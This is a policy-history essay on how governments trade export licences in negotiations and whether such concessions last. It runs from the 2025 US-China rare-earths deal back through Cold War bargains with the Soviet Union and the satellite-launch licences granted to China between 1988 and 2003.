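# Trading export licences in trade negotiations, and whether such concessions last

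## What is traded when an export licence enters a trade deal?

In June 2025 the United States agreed to lift export controls it had imposed on China a few weeks earlier. In return, as Hubenko reported in *China and US confirm agreement on trade framework* (2025), China promised to review and approve applications to export controlled goods, above all rare earths, which are metals needed for electric vehicles, hard drives and military equipment.

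An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. Governments require one for dual-use items, meaning goods, programs or know-how with both civil and military uses. Officials normally consider who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the item. When the licence is part of a trade deal, they also consider what the other government will give in return. A licensing concession is a promise to grant licences, restore them or stop requiring them in exchange for something else. Linkage is the wider practice of making a decision in one field depend on the other side's conduct in another. Governments have struck such bargains since the Cold War, over machinery, satellites, reactors, telephone equipment and, lately, the chips that train AI models. The government making the concession usually promises that its officials will use their discretion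 in a certain way, but they keep that discretion after the deal is signed. Whether the promise lasts therefore depends partly on its legal form.

### Who grants licences, and for what purposes

In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses dual-use exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The previous law last expired in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls running until 2018.

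Munitions and nuclear exports fall under other laws. The State Department licenses munitions under the Arms Export Control Act. The Atomic Energy Act covers reactors and nuclear fuel, and it requires a formal nuclear cooperation agreement with the receiving country, called a 123 agreement, before any major export. The difference matters for bargaining because a 123 agreement has to go before Congress, while a concession on dual-use items can be as small as a letter to one company.

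Congress set out the purposes of dual-use controls in the Act's statement of policy, in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019). The government may use controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy. It may use them only as far as necessary to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or to further US foreign policy significantly or fulfil international obligations. A longer list of aims includes stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving American military superiority, strengthening the defence industry and protecting human rights. The list does not include bargaining leverage or revenue. The statement's last paragraph permits any use of the authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" set out before it.

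This may not bind a negotiator tightly. "Foreign policy" is a broad phrase, and a president who trades a licence for minerals can argue that securing the minerals is foreign policy. But Congress also wrote that unilateral controls on goods widely available elsewhere are generally less effective, and that the government should limit them to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. Controlling an ordinary commodity in order to have something to lift later fits badly with that provision. Lifting a control meets fewer obstacles than imposing one. One exception is licensing militarily significant items for countries that the Secretary of State has found to support terrorism repeatedly. The two departments must notify committees of Congress at least 30 days before Commerce issues such a licence.

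### The instruments a negotiator can move

The narrowest concession is a single licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives the bureau nine days for a first check, after which it may send the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as no objection. If the departments disagree, the dispute can go through three interagency bodies to the President. Officials must settle each application or pass it to the President within 90 days, though some delays do not count, such as the wait for another government's assurances about how the buyer will use the item. Fergusson and colleagues add that the President has no deadline. A promise of approval may therefore take months to become a licence, and the Commerce Department cannot be sure of keeping it without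 the support of the other departments or the President. China's promise in June 2025 was also open-ended. Export Compliance Daily's *US-China Deal Signed to Ease Respective Export Controls, Lutnick Says* (2025) quotes a Chinese spokesperson as offering approval for applications "that meet the conditions in accordance with the law", without setting a quantity or a date.

A US export licence normally runs for four years, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice, and can order the return of a shipment already on its way. The regulation tied revocation to a known or imminent violation until BIS deleted that wording in 2011. *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011), published in the Federal Register, explained that the United States might later have an interest in preventing an export it had licensed, "including a foreign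 policy interest". An exporter who has broken no rule can therefore lose a licence because US foreign policy has changed.

A presumption of approval or denial is the stated starting point from which officials judge a whole class of licence applications. BIS can replace either presumption with the other by publishing a rule, and the 2018 Act lets it do so without prior notice or public comment, so the change can take effect in days. Under a more favourable presumption, exporters still have to apply and the departments still have to review the applications. A government that has second thoughts can therefore leave applications undecided without changing the published policy.

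The Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a special licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often refuses. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who is on the list, voting within 30 days of receiving a proposal. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add a name, but only a unanimous vote can remove one or change its terms. A delisting is therefore formally harder to grant than to reverse. But a department that loses the vote can appeal to higher bodies, where a majority is enough, and finally to the President, so a president can get a company removed despite objections. The unanimity rule still forces the objecting departments to put their objection on record, and may delay the removal by some weeks.

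A denial order bars a named company from receiving any item subject to US export rules, which makes it far harsher than a listing. The *Temporary denials* section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lets an Assistant Secretary of Commerce issue one without a hearing, for up to 180 days, to prevent an imminent violation. The Assistant Secretary can renew it repeatedly, for up to a year at a time where violations appear to form a pattern. The company may appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to make a recommendation, and the Under Secretary then has five to decide. The order stays in force during the appeal. Settlements of export-control cases can also include denial orders. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's settlement rules, the official who signs may suspend the sanction on conditions, which lets the company keep trading,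 and may later revoke the suspension. Because denial orders exist to punish or prevent violations, a negotiator who gives one up for a trade concession is also giving up law enforcement.

BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Practitioners call this an "is informed" letter, and it is perhaps the most convenient instrument for bargaining because it requires no published rule. Synopsys (2025), an American maker of chip-design software, received such a letter about China on 29 May 2025 and suspended its financial guidance the same day. A second letter, which Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July, rescinded the restriction with immediate effect. Siemens, which sells similar software, had restored its Chinese customers' full access by 3 July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design,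 Energy Companies* (2025). The same article reports that BIS reminded Enterprise Products Partners, a pipeline company, that every other export rule still applied to it. Rescinding a letter only returns a company to the rules it faced before the letter.

Two further instruments have a built-in end date. A temporary general licence authorises a whole class of transactions for a fixed time, so that exporters need not apply individually. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued one covering the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, at first for 90 days. BIS can withdraw such a licence early or decline to renew it. The second instrument, a stay, suspends a rule, which remains in the regulations but has no force until the stay ends. BIS has stayed its Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own. The bureau's *Extension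 of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged that stay by two months, taking effect four days after BIS filed it, without public comment. China's Commerce Ministry likewise extended a suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months in November 2026, though it still required exporters to apply for licences, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

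The executive branch can reverse every one of these concessions, most of them within days and without asking Congress. They differ more in what happens if nobody acts. A rescinded letter or a delisting remains in effect, but a temporary general licence or a stay expires and the control returns automatically, so the government that received the concession has to bargain for it again before each deadline. This may well be what makes temporary concessions attractive to the government granting them. Congress could remove some of the executive's discretion by statute, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that it was considering doing so in early December 2026.

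### Three kinds of bargain

The bargain behind an export licence depends on why the government imposed the control. *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, an October 2025 article in Just Security, separates "foundational" controls, which are central to long-term security, from "transactional" ones, which a government imposes to gain leverage. It also describes a newer practice of granting licences in return for a share of the revenue. This gives three kinds of bargain: relief from a foundational control, relief from a transactional control, and paid access.

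In security relief, a government loosens a control that it imposed because it thought the item would be dangerous in the other side's hands. If that judgment was right, the concession harms the government's security, and the harm grows with every item shipped. But Just Security points to older entries on the US control list, such as certain machine tools, that may no longer deserve control because technology has moved on. Where such goods are already on sale inside China, Washington could release them at little risk, though the concession would also be worth less to Beijing.

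A government that grants leverage relief gives up almost nothing except the leverage. In the spring of 2025 the United States restricted exports of ethane, a gas used to make petrochemicals, which is widely available from other suppliers and has no close link to military production. Just Security concludes that American negotiators imposed this control, and others announced with it, to gain leverage over China before the June talks. When Washington lifted them, China got back what it had been buying a few weeks before. But a government that has won something this way has a reason to do it again, and its counterpart has a reason to build up a stock of controls of its own. Allies also grow reluctant to copy American controls that Washington may later trade away.

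It can be hard to tell a control imposed for security from one imposed for leverage, because the difference is motive and governments rarely admit to seeking leverage. The restrictions of spring 2025 covered chip-design software as well as ethane, and it is easy to make a security case for the software. A reasonable test is whether the government would want the control even if the other side had nothing to offer. It also helps to know whether the control was in place before the dispute began, and whether officials gave a security reason for it at the time.

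Under paid access, a government grants licences in return for money or investment. In August 2025 the Trump administration said that the chip designers Nvidia and AMD could have licences to sell certain AI chips to China if they paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. Here the exporter pays, and the foreign government may have promised nothing. The legality of this arrangement is uncertain. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and under the United States Code "no fee may be charged" in connection with a licence application. The government might reply that a share of later sales is not a fee for handling an application, but that reading looks strained when the licence depends on the payment. Paid access could last because the licensing government earns more the longer the sales go on. That is a concern for anyone who thinks the control was protecting something, because the income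 gives the government a reason not to restore it.

### Three tests of durability

People who disagree about whether a concession "held" are often measuring different things. Three separate tests avoid the confusion.

Legal survival is how long the rule, order or agreement that carries the concession stays in force. It is the easiest of the three to establish, since most of the documents have dates. Delivery is the goods or technology that moved because of the concession. After leverage relief, most of the trade that resumes would have happened anyway if nobody had imposed the control, so the right comparison is with the months before the control. Lasting effect is what remains after the concession ends, such as equipment the buyer keeps, knowledge its engineers have gained, or customers switching to home suppliers because they no longer trust the foreign source. It is the hardest to measure,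 and it can go against the interests of either side.

Suppose that Country A makes precision lathes and Country B mines a metal that A needs. A agrees to stop requiring export licences for lathes, B agrees to ship the metal, and A's new rule stays in force for ten years. But B's government worries about depending on A and tells its factories to buy lathes made at home, so A sells only three in that time. The concession lasts legally but leads to almost no sales, which anyone who looked only at A's regulations would miss.

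Suppose instead that A only suspends the licence requirement, and reinstates it after six months because the metal has stopped coming. B's factories bought 400 lathes in that time, so the concession delivered a lot even though it didn't last long in law. The lathes will work for another twenty years, and A can do little about it beyond refusing spare parts.

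## Were export licences bargained over during the Cold War?

Critics of the 2025 bargains with China often treat them as a break with tradition. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, states that export controls "were never treated as bargaining chips". Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former official, had earlier called them "non-negotiable and not chits to be traded off" and said they are never part of trade talks, according to Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Quoted by World Trade Online on US-China Dialogue*. Matt Axelrod, another lawyer, made the weaker claim that the concessions to China could destabilise a longstanding norm, according to Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Discusses U.S. Export Control Concessions with Dow Jones Risk Journal* (2025). A few past exceptions would disprove the first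 two claims but not Axelrod's.

The CSIS researchers qualify their claim by allowing that governments adjusted controls when technology, threats or an adversary's behaviour changed. Much depends on what counts as behaviour. If an army starts using civilian trucks in a war, there is a security reason to stop selling parts to the truck factory. But if the same government puts dissidents on trial, the parts are no more dangerous than before, and anyone who withholds them is trying to influence the trials or at least to protest.

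Becker (1984) called these two policies denial and leverage in *Economic Leverage on the Soviet Union in the 1980s*, a RAND study for the Pentagon. Denial limits an adversary's power, usually its military power. Leverage aims to change what the adversary's leaders do by granting or withholding goods. Between 1972 and 1982 Washington applied both to the Soviet Union, often through the same licensing office.

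### CoCom and the limits of American control

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the main body for denying exports to Communist countries. In the early 1980s its members were the United States and 14 allies: the NATO countries except Iceland and Spain, plus Japan. They kept a common list of goods and technology to withhold and reviewed it about every three years. A member could request an exception to sell a listed item. The committee was informal, worked confidentially and by consensus, and could not punish members that did not comply.

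Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), thought CoCom worked well for equipment of direct military use, where its members agreed. They disagreed about controls on other exports. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) describes Japan and the main West European governments as treating technology sales to the East chiefly as an economic matter and largely avoiding controls for political ends. The US control list included 38 items that the allies did not restrict.

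Washington could grant or refuse its own licences as it liked, but it needed allied help to cut off Soviet supply. American law still allowed the government to use licences for political purposes. The Export Administration Act of 1979 separated national security controls, which covered goods of military significance, from foreign policy controls. Before imposing a foreign policy control, the President had to consider how likely it was to achieve its purpose. Congress probably would not have written that test if controls had always been based only on the goods' military risk.

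### Licences as a reward for détente

The first peacetime export control law, passed in 1949, let officials restrict goods that merely strengthened a Communist economy. Congress dropped that aim in 1969, which allowed trade to expand during détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a declaration of principles in Moscow, and the Soviet Union bought a large amount of American grain. American firms also sold about half a billion dollars' worth of heavy equipment for a truck factory on the Kama River, under licences from the Nixon and Ford administrations.

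Henry Kissinger, who directed this policy under Nixon, wanted linkage to be a continuous policy, with rewards as well as punishments. He also thought that commercial ties would, over time, give a country too much to lose from aggression. These two ideas conflict. As Becker points out, a government that is waiting for the ties to form tends to excuse bad conduct in the meantime, and its threats lose force. OTA also noted that pressure works best once the ties are strong, when it may no longer be necessary. The Kama licences look more like part of a general reward than like licences that were each exchanged for a specific concession.

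Judged by what was delivered, the licences for the Kama truck plant were a substantial concession. The plant became the largest truck factory in the world, and its American equipment included an IBM computer. From 1977 Washington received reports that the Soviet military was using Kama trucks and engines, and there was later evidence of the trucks in Afghanistan. The Commerce Department found that nobody had broken the terms of the licences, because they did not restrict who could use the trucks. Washington could slow the factory's expansion by refusing later licences, but the Soviets kept what had already been built.

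In 1974 Congress set more explicit conditions on trade. The Jackson-Vanik amendment made normal tariffs and government export credits depend on free emigration, chiefly with Soviet Jews in mind, and a companion measure capped new credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million. Moscow repudiated the trade treaty that the two sides had spent two years negotiating. These bargains concerned tariffs and credit rather than licences, but they provide the best figures on whether linkage changed Soviet conduct. Jewish emigration had risen to almost 35,000 in 1973. It fell to 20,700 in 1974 and 13,300 in 1975, then recovered to nearly 30,000 in 1978. Some observers concluded that the threat had increased emigration and that carrying it out had reduced it. Others thought emigration mostly depended on how many people wanted to leave, which was affected by such things as the 1973 war in the Middle East and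 job prospects in Israel. OTA could not settle the question because the Soviet government kept the number of applications secret.

### The TASS computer and the oil equipment

In 1978, after Soviet courts had sentenced several dissidents, President Carter cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Rand computer to TASS, the Soviet state news agency. He also required licences for all exports of American oil technology to the Soviet Union, which left a $144 million drilling-equipment plant from Dresser Industries in doubt. Time's 1978 article *Is trade a good weapon?* describes the argument inside the administration. National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and his allies in Congress believed that the Soviet Union was short of energy and dependent on American technology, so a ban could win political concessions. Commerce Secretary Juanita Kreps, supported by the State Department and the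 Treasury, expected no effect on human rights and some harm to American firms. One official asked whether Moscow would free dissidents over "a computer that they could buy from the French".

Military risk does not easily explain the computer decision. OTA noted that the manufacturer had already reduced the machine's capabilities. Carter cancelled the sale to show displeasure at the treatment of dissidents. The oil rule is an even clearer counterexample to "never". Carter created a licence requirement where there had been none, and its supporters expected to get something for it. In that respect it resembles the ethane controls of 2025.

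### Huntington's case for leverage, and the objections

*Trade, Technology, and Leverage* (1978), by Huntington, Holzman and colleagues, gave the fullest defence of this approach in the journal *Foreign Policy* that autumn. Becker calls the lead essay, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, the basic statement of the Carter administration's approach. Huntington thought that relations with Moscow had entered a new era in about 1973, different from both the early Cold War, when America was generally the stronger power, and the brief transition to détente, and that economic policy had to fit it. He argued that rewards gave more leverage on the Soviets than punishments did. But a reward gives leverage only if the giver can withdraw it, so he also wanted Washington to be able to close the "technological door" when Soviet conduct called for it. That required central control of all economic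 dealings with the East, instead of separate decisions by departments that disagreed with one another.

The economists Franklyn Holzman and Richard Portes responded in the same issue, as did John Kiser, Maurice Mountain and Robert Klitgaard. A year later OTA set out the general case against trade leverage. Its main objection was that very few advanced products were available only from American firms. The best candidates were certain computers and some oil and gas equipment, and even there the American advantage was shrinking. Japan was catching up in computers. American firms had a monopoly in the West on electric submersible pumps and two kinds of blowout preventer, but the Soviet Union had already bought most of the important oil equipment it needed until the mid-1980s. An embargo could seriously erode the American position within two or three years.

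OTA also doubted that Moscow would give up its claim to be a global power, or the suppression of dissent on which the regime rested, in exchange for any machine. Allowing emigration was a smaller concession. Critics of public ultimatums added that they made it harder to give in, because national pride was then at stake. Even successful pressure might work only once, since the target country would avoid depending on the goods again.

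Huntington's side could answer that quiet diplomacy had achieved little and that the Soviet need for technology was real. In 1977 the CIA had predicted that Soviet oil output would peak and then fall sharply by the mid-1980s. That fall did not come, and the next four years tested the rest of the argument.

### Afghanistan: suspended licences and embargoed grain

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Early in January the Carter administration suspended every outstanding individual licence for exports to the Soviet Union and stopped processing new applications. The suspension covered all these licences for a few months and only some of them afterwards. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), which updated the earlier study, reports that exporters returned more than 1,000 licences. Officials cancelled over 500 of them without review because they had expired or the goods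 had already been shipped. Of the rest, officials reinstated 281 and revoked 120, and most of the others lapsed or were cancelled.

The new rules lasted longer. The United States stopped asking CoCom for exceptions for the Soviet Union, apart from a few humanitarian and security cases, and the other members agreed to do the same. It then denied every application to sell high technology to the Soviet Union until at least September 1981. It also stopped supplying the Kama factory, whose trucks were in use in the war. Both measures fit the CSIS account fairly well, since an invasion is a change in behaviour that bears on military risk. Ingersoll-Rand, an American machinery maker, lost an $8 million contract for an engine assembly line at Kama. The Reagan administration reported that the denial had greatly delayed Soviet engine production, but according to the company, the Soviet Union ordered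 replacement equipment from a subsidiary of Fiat. Ingersoll-Rand could no longer get political risk insurance and dropped another $60 million of proposed sales.

The main part of Carter's response was a partial grain embargo. The United States had agreed to sell up to 25 million tonnes of wheat and corn in the year to September 1980, but he limited sales to the 8 million tonnes guaranteed by an earlier agreement. The embargo is a useful comparison, even though grain is not a dual-use item, because the United States dominated the market. It supplied 40 percent of the wheat in world trade and a far larger share of the corn. Most other exporters promised not to fill the gap, but Argentina refused.

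Despite the embargo, the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in the 1979-80 season, perhaps 3 to 6 million fewer than it had wanted. American exporters had provided 74 percent of its imported wheat and coarse grain in 1978-79; two years later they provided under 24 percent. Price support for American farmers added about $2 billion to the federal budget. OTA concluded that the embargo probably cost the American economy at least as much as it cost the Soviet Union. Becker, however, thought that farmers had exaggerated their losses, and that the embargo was partly vindicated because Moscow had to keep putting resources into its inefficient farms.

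Farm organisations and members of Congress from both parties campaigned against the embargo, and Ronald Reagan made its failure an issue in the 1980 election. He lifted it on 24 April 1981, although Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Farmers then gained protections that makers of industrial equipment did not. In 1981 Congress required the government to compensate farmers if it singled out farm goods again, and in 1982 it protected existing contracts for delivery within 270 days. In August 1983 the administration signed a five-year agreement to sell the Soviet Union 9 to 12 million tonnes of grain a year, and gave up the right to interrupt those sales for foreign policy reasons.

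### The pipeline controls and the November 1982 settlement

In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. Reagan held Moscow responsible, and on 29 December he extended the licence requirement to equipment for transporting and refining oil and gas. Since his administration had also stopped issuing licences for the Soviet Union, this amounted to an embargo. It affected a planned pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, which his administration already disliked. European firms were building compressor turbines for the pipeline with rotors and blades from General Electric.

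On 22 June 1982 the administration went further and forbade foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American firms to supply such equipment, even if it contained no American parts or was already under contract. The European Community's foreign ministers called the measure a breach of international law. The French government ordered its companies to honour their contracts, and the British government followed. On 26 August Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, shipped three compressors to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department responded with a temporary denial order, which it narrowed in early September to oil and gas goods and data. It also imposed sanctions on other firms in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany as they defied the ban.

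Reagan lifted both the controls and the sanctions on 13 November 1982, although Soviet policy had not changed. He announced that the main allies had agreed to study common policies on energy purchases from the Soviet Union, on credit and on strategic exports, and to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas until the studies were done. Delaying new gas contracts required little of them, because a weak economy had already reduced demand for the gas. It is uncertain whether the studies were formally a condition for lifting the controls, and the French government denied being party to any such agreement. OTA thought the exchange seemed obvious to observers, even if one participant would not admit to it. The United States had imposed the licence requirement to punish Moscow, but ended up trading it to its own allies in return for the studies.

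The administration estimated that the oil and gas controls would cost American firms $300 million to $600 million in exports over three years. The extension to foreign subsidiaries and licensees could have cost those companies up to $1.6 billion more had it stayed in force. These losses were small for the whole economy but large for a few firms. Before Carter's controls of 1978, Caterpillar held 85 percent of the Soviet market for pipelaying tractors, and its Japanese rival Komatsu held 15 percent. Caterpillar said that by 1983 the shares had reversed. The Soviet Union kept buying from Komatsu even after the controls were lifted, and in March 1983 Komatsu announced an order for 500 machines worth $210 million.

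The gains to the United States are harder to establish. Some intelligence suggested that the embargo had delayed the pipeline, but OTA was cautious about this because large Soviet projects usually ran late and the existing pipelines had spare capacity. Officials also claimed that American firmness had made the allies more cooperative in CoCom. Many observers instead credited technical evidence, saying that the allies listened when Washington could prove that a specific technology had gone into Soviet weapons. The purpose of the controls was never clear. At different times they were supposed to protest against martial law, keep Europe from depending on Soviet gas, hold back the Soviet economy, deny Moscow hard currency and object to forced labour on the pipeline, so Moscow could not easily have worked out which concession would end them.

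### Who was right about leverage?

The later episodes supported the objections to using trade restrictions as pressure that OTA had collected in 1979. Other suppliers replaced most of the grain, the tractors and the assembly line, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan. In 1983 OTA concluded that nobody had convincingly shown that trade sanctions had led the Soviet Union to moderate its policies. It added that such an effect would be virtually impossible to prove, so the finding does not rule out some small influence. But a policy this costly to the country that imposes it needs stronger evidence that it works.

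Huntington could fairly have said that this was not his policy. He had recommended rewards, and Becker found none in the leverage attempts of the early 1980s. Congress had closed off large credits in 1974, so Washington had little left to offer except lifting punishments. Becker thought the best chance of success lay in attaching large economic benefits or penalties to fairly minor political aims. Washington usually attached small ones to major aims, as when it withheld some grain to try to get the Soviet army out of Afghanistan.

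The United States used something like Huntington's carrot in one place, Eastern Europe, where it gave easier licensing terms to countries that kept some distance from Moscow or treated their own people better. It relaxed its rules for Hungary in June 1980, citing Hungary's emigration policy and domestic liberalism as well as a new US-Hungarian trade agreement. The value of approved high-technology exports to Eastern Europe rose from $127 million in 1979 to $340 million in 1980. It is not clear how much the prospect of licences influenced Hungary's conduct, but in this case, at least, the reward was proportionate to what Washington was asking for.

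The larger problem with Huntington's plan was that it needed a government able to allow and stop trade at will. Farmers and their representatives in Congress forced the government to allow some trade, and European governments kept other trade going against American orders. The Europeans had the largest inducement to offer, the gas pipeline, but Becker observes that they never tried to act together, even to get better commercial terms for it. Huntington may have been right that rewards work better than threats, but he underestimated how many people other than the President would have a say in granting or withdrawing them.

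### What is left of "never"

Export licences were sometimes bargained over during the Cold War. Carter used them to put pressure on Moscow over dissidents, and Reagan gave up a set of controls in what looked very much like an exchange with his allies. OTA listed as one advantage of a proposed list of militarily critical technologies that goods on it could be made immune from use as political leverage, which suggests that they were not already immune.

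A narrower version holds up better. The bargaining was mostly over controls that the United States imposed alone, such as those on oil equipment. The allied list of goods with direct military uses was bargained over less, although the exceptions of the détente years did cover listed goods. Washington also asked Moscow for political conduct rather than for Soviet export licences in return for its own. The rare-earths deal of June 2025 was different. TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* described American controls as having become "explicitly up for negotiation". Wolf's statement that controls are never part of trade talks is therefore closer to the Soviet record than the claim that nobody used them as bargaining chips. However, the Hungarian case counts against his statement, as do the satellite licences that Washington later used in its dealings with China.

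## What did satellite licences buy from China between 1988 and 2003?

In exchange for satellite licences, China made promises about its missile exports and eventually published a set of export rules, but it did not stop the exports. Over these fifteen years, American presidents allowed Chinese rockets to launch American satellites, then blocked the launches, then allowed them again, usually in response to what Chinese companies were selling to Pakistan.

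### Why a civilian satellite was a missile problem

The satellites carried telephone calls and television, and many of the early buyers were not Chinese. The problem was that the rockets used to launch them shared technology with ballistic missiles. Kan (2003), in *China*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, notes that the CSS-4, a Chinese intercontinental missile, also served as the booster for the Long March 2, 3 and 4 space rockets. The CIA compared eleven kinds of equipment in space rockets and ballistic missiles and found that six were the same in both, including engines, propellants and the staging mechanisms that drop spent sections in flight. Four more, including guidance, were similar enough to need a case-by-case comparison, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

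Sending a satellite to China for launch gave away none of this, provided that Chinese engineers could not examine it. But a satellite maker wants the launch to work, and its engineers know a good deal about why rockets fail, so they could help China fix its rockets. Each launch also brought money to China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold launches, and to the missile factories behind it. When China began buying satellites itself, there was a further worry that its military might use them. In 1991 China's leader, Jiang Zemin, said that the country should build one telecommunications system for both civil and military use.

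### The opening bargain

In 1988 private customers could not use the American space shuttle, and other American launchers were scarce. *The international trade in launch services* (van Fenema, 1999) describes how the Hong Kong company AsiaSat turned instead to China Great Wall. AsiaSat's satellite came from the American firm Hughes, so it needed an export licence. President Reagan's Economic Policy Council met on 7 September to consider two licence applications, according to a White House memorandum in the CIA's *Presidential Decision on the Use of Chinese Space Launch Services* (1988). Two days later the administration told Congress that it would approve licences, with conditions, for one AsiaSat satellite and two Australian ones.

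China met the conditions by signing agreements. The *Memorandum of Agreement on Satellite Technology Safeguards*, signed in December 1988, was meant to prevent unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology. Nobody could approach the satellite without a badge from the American side, Americans had to escort everyone else, and China promised to return any crash debris without examining it. Washington could suspend or revoke the licences if it found clear evidence of a breach. A companion agreement, the *Memorandum of Agreement on Liability for Satellite Launches* (1988, text from the Japanese space agency, JAXA), covered the two governments' liability for the launches. Both agreements applied only to the AsiaSat and Australian satellites. In January 1989 China also agreed to charge prices "on a par" with Western competitors and to launch no more than nine American-built satellites through 1994.

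Each condition dealt with a harm that the launches themselves might cause, such as leaking technology or undercutting American rocket companies. For about five months, China did not have to change its conduct in any other field.

### Tiananmen and the thirteen waivers

In June 1989 the Chinese government violently suppressed demonstrations around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Congress responded with sanctions, set out most fully in a law of February 1990. The law suspended nuclear cooperation with China and exports of munitions, crime-control equipment and satellites for launch by China. The President could waive a suspension by reporting to Congress that the waiver was in "the national interest".

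Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects between December 1989 and February 1998, seven of them in 1996. The national-interest test did not require China to do anything in return, and it is hard to find any improvement in human rights that resulted from the waivers. Bush justified his April 1991 waiver, for Australian and Swedish satellites, partly by saying that China would not be the user. That argument became less useful as Clinton approved satellites for China's own use, such as Chinasat-7.

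Still, a sanction that a president repeatedly waives has some bargaining value, because he can delay each waiver or refuse it for another reason. On the day he approved the Australian and Swedish satellites, Bush refused a licence for American parts in a Chinese satellite, the Dongfanghong-3, citing "serious proliferation concerns". He waived the sanctions for those parts in September 1992, six months after settling the first dispute over Chinese missiles.

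### Licences for missile promises

That dispute concerned the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a set of voluntary guidelines under which supplier countries restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The M-11 can do that, according to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2004). Chinese companies were supplying M-11 technology to Pakistan. American law required sanctions on such companies, and the sanctions were harsher for whole missiles than for components.

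Bush declared the first sanctions in May 1991. They blocked exports of supercomputers, missile technology and satellites for launch in China, apart from the satellites he had just approved. In November, after Secretary of State James Baker had visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China "intends to abide" by the MTCR. In February 1992 it said that China would follow the guidelines once Washington lifted the sanctions, and Bush lifted them on 23 March. They stayed off for 17 months, but China probably broke its promise after about eight. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, later testified that China delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992. Kan notes that this may have been retaliation for Bush's decision to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. If so, Beijing was also practising linkage, by tying its missile exports to US arms sales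 to Taiwan, an issue that probably mattered to it far more than launch fees.

The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 24 August 1993 over M-11 missile equipment, though not over complete missiles. The State Department said the sanctions blocked all satellite licences, while the Commerce Department said they blocked none. Satellite makers lobbied hard, and Norman Augustine, the chairman of Martin Marietta, wrote to Vice President Gore that the sanctions made American companies look like "an unreliable supplier". In November Clinton accepted a compromise that freed two satellites and held back five, and in January 1994 his administration exempted commercial communications satellites from the sanctions.

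In October 1994 China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms 300 kilometres. American negotiators wanted that phrase because it would cover the M-11. The administration waived the remaining sanctions on 1 November. Nine months before China's promise, the administration had already given up the part of the sanctions that mattered most to the American satellite industry.

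This relief lasted much longer, 63 months, until the State Department stopped processing satellite licences for China in February 2000. How long China kept its side depends on whether helping Pakistan build its own missiles counts as a breach. There is no clear report of China sending Pakistan more complete M-11s after 1994. But American intelligence reportedly concluded in 1996 that China had supplied blueprints and equipment for a missile factory in Pakistan, where construction had allegedly begun in 1995. The factory may have done more harm than another shipment would have, because a Pakistan able to build the missile would no longer need to import it.

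In March 1998 an official on Clinton's National Security Council proposed a much larger exchange. If China cooperated further on missile exports, the United States would support Chinese membership of the MTCR, issue a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions for future satellite launches and raise the launch quota. At the Beijing summit that June, Chinese leaders declined to join the MTCR but said they were "actively studying" the question. By then the offer was losing value because Congress had begun to investigate the launches.

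The last exchange came on 21 November 2000. China said it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and promised to publish a comprehensive control list for missile-related exports, including dual-use items. In return, the United States waived sanctions for China's past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, agreed to resume processing satellite licences, though not necessarily to approve any, and agreed to discuss extending the launch-trade agreement. The bargain lasted just over nine months. On 1 September 2001 the State Department sanctioned a Chinese metallurgical company that had reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components in the first months of that year. The law treated Chinese government activity in missiles, space and electronics as a single "person", so one company's sale again blocked satellites for the whole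 Chinese space industry.

China published the promised export rules in August 2002, 21 months after the pledge and two months before a summit with President George W. Bush. In September 2003 the State Department imposed further missile sanctions, this time on the arms company NORINCO, and these blocked satellites for another two years.

China moved from a vague statement of intent in 1991 to a control list modelled on the MTCR's by 2002, which could be read as slow progress. The threat of losing launches may well have helped, though so did the approach of summits. The argument against this reading is that every promise left room for the next transfer. The two governments did not even describe the commitment consistently. In 1996 the State Department said China had agreed to control exports in line with both the MTCR guidelines and the annex, which lists the controlled items. By 2000, according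 to a Senate committee, the department was arguing that China had accepted only the guidelines.

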